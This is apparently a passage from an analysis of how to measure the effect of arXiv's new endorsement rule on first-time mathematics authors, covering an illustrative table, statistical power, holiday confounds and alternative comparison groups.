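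| Papers by first-time mathematics authors | Before | Expected without the change | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 500 | 475 | 400 | −75 |
| Rejected | 100 | 95 | 40 | −55 |
| Accepted | 400 | 380 | 360 | −20 |

In this example the rule stopped 75 papers, of which moderators would have rejected 55 and accepted 20. The drop in submissions doesn't separate these two groups, and the drop in rejections leaves out the 20 acceptable papers. arXiv needs both counts to weigh the time moderators save against the acceptable papers readers lose.

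The number of newcomers in mathematics limits how small an effect the test could detect. *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025), arXiv's monthly list for mathematics, has 5,424 entries, including papers whose main category is in another field. If newcomers submitted a little under a fifth of these, as Wang's figures suggest for arXiv as a whole, that would be at most about 1,000 papers a month. Chance alone typically moves a count of 1,000 by about 32 (its square root), or 3%, so the test could detect a fall of 15% but not one of 3%. arXiv should also count each paper only under its main category, since a paper listed in both mathematics and computer science would otherwise fall into both groups.

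The gap between the two dates is also short and includes the winter holidays. If mathematicians take longer breaks than other researchers, the difference would look like an effect of the rule. arXiv could check this by running the same comparison for the previous winter, when no rule changed. It should also follow, for about six months, the people who asked for an endorsement in December, to separate those who posted late from those who never posted.

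Wang's estimate for mathematics, a 6% decline in newcomers that could be due to chance, doesn't replace this test. If Wang dated the change to 21 January in every field, the estimate mostly compares weeks under the new rule with each other, so it would show little or no effect even if the December change had a large one.

For the months after 21 January, when all fields had the same rule, arXiv could compare newcomers with established authors in the same field. Both groups faced the English requirement and, from May, the threat of a ban. The comparison should stop at the end of September, because the cap mainly restricts people with several papers to submit. This comparison would be less reliable than the one with mathematics, because AI tools may help newcomers more than established authors. A sudden change on 21 January would be better evidence of the rule's effect than a gradual one over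 the following months.

Some papers would move from the new-author group to the established-author group. A student who can't find an endorser may ask an advisor to submit their joint paper. The paper still reaches arXiv, but it would appear lost in a count of first-time submitters. arXiv could reduce this error by checking both who submitted the paper and whether its first author has appeared on the server before.

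Moderators might also have become stricter or more lenient with newcomers after January. It would help to have a measure that doesn't depend on their decisions, such as the share of each submitted manuscript's references that match no known work. Software could calculate this for both accepted and rejected papers, although it would miss bad papers whose references are real.

Outside researchers can do only part of this, because arXiv's public counts by field and month leave out rejected papers and unfinished submissions. But Zhao and colleagues had access to rejected manuscripts, and a similar arrangement would let other researchers run the test.
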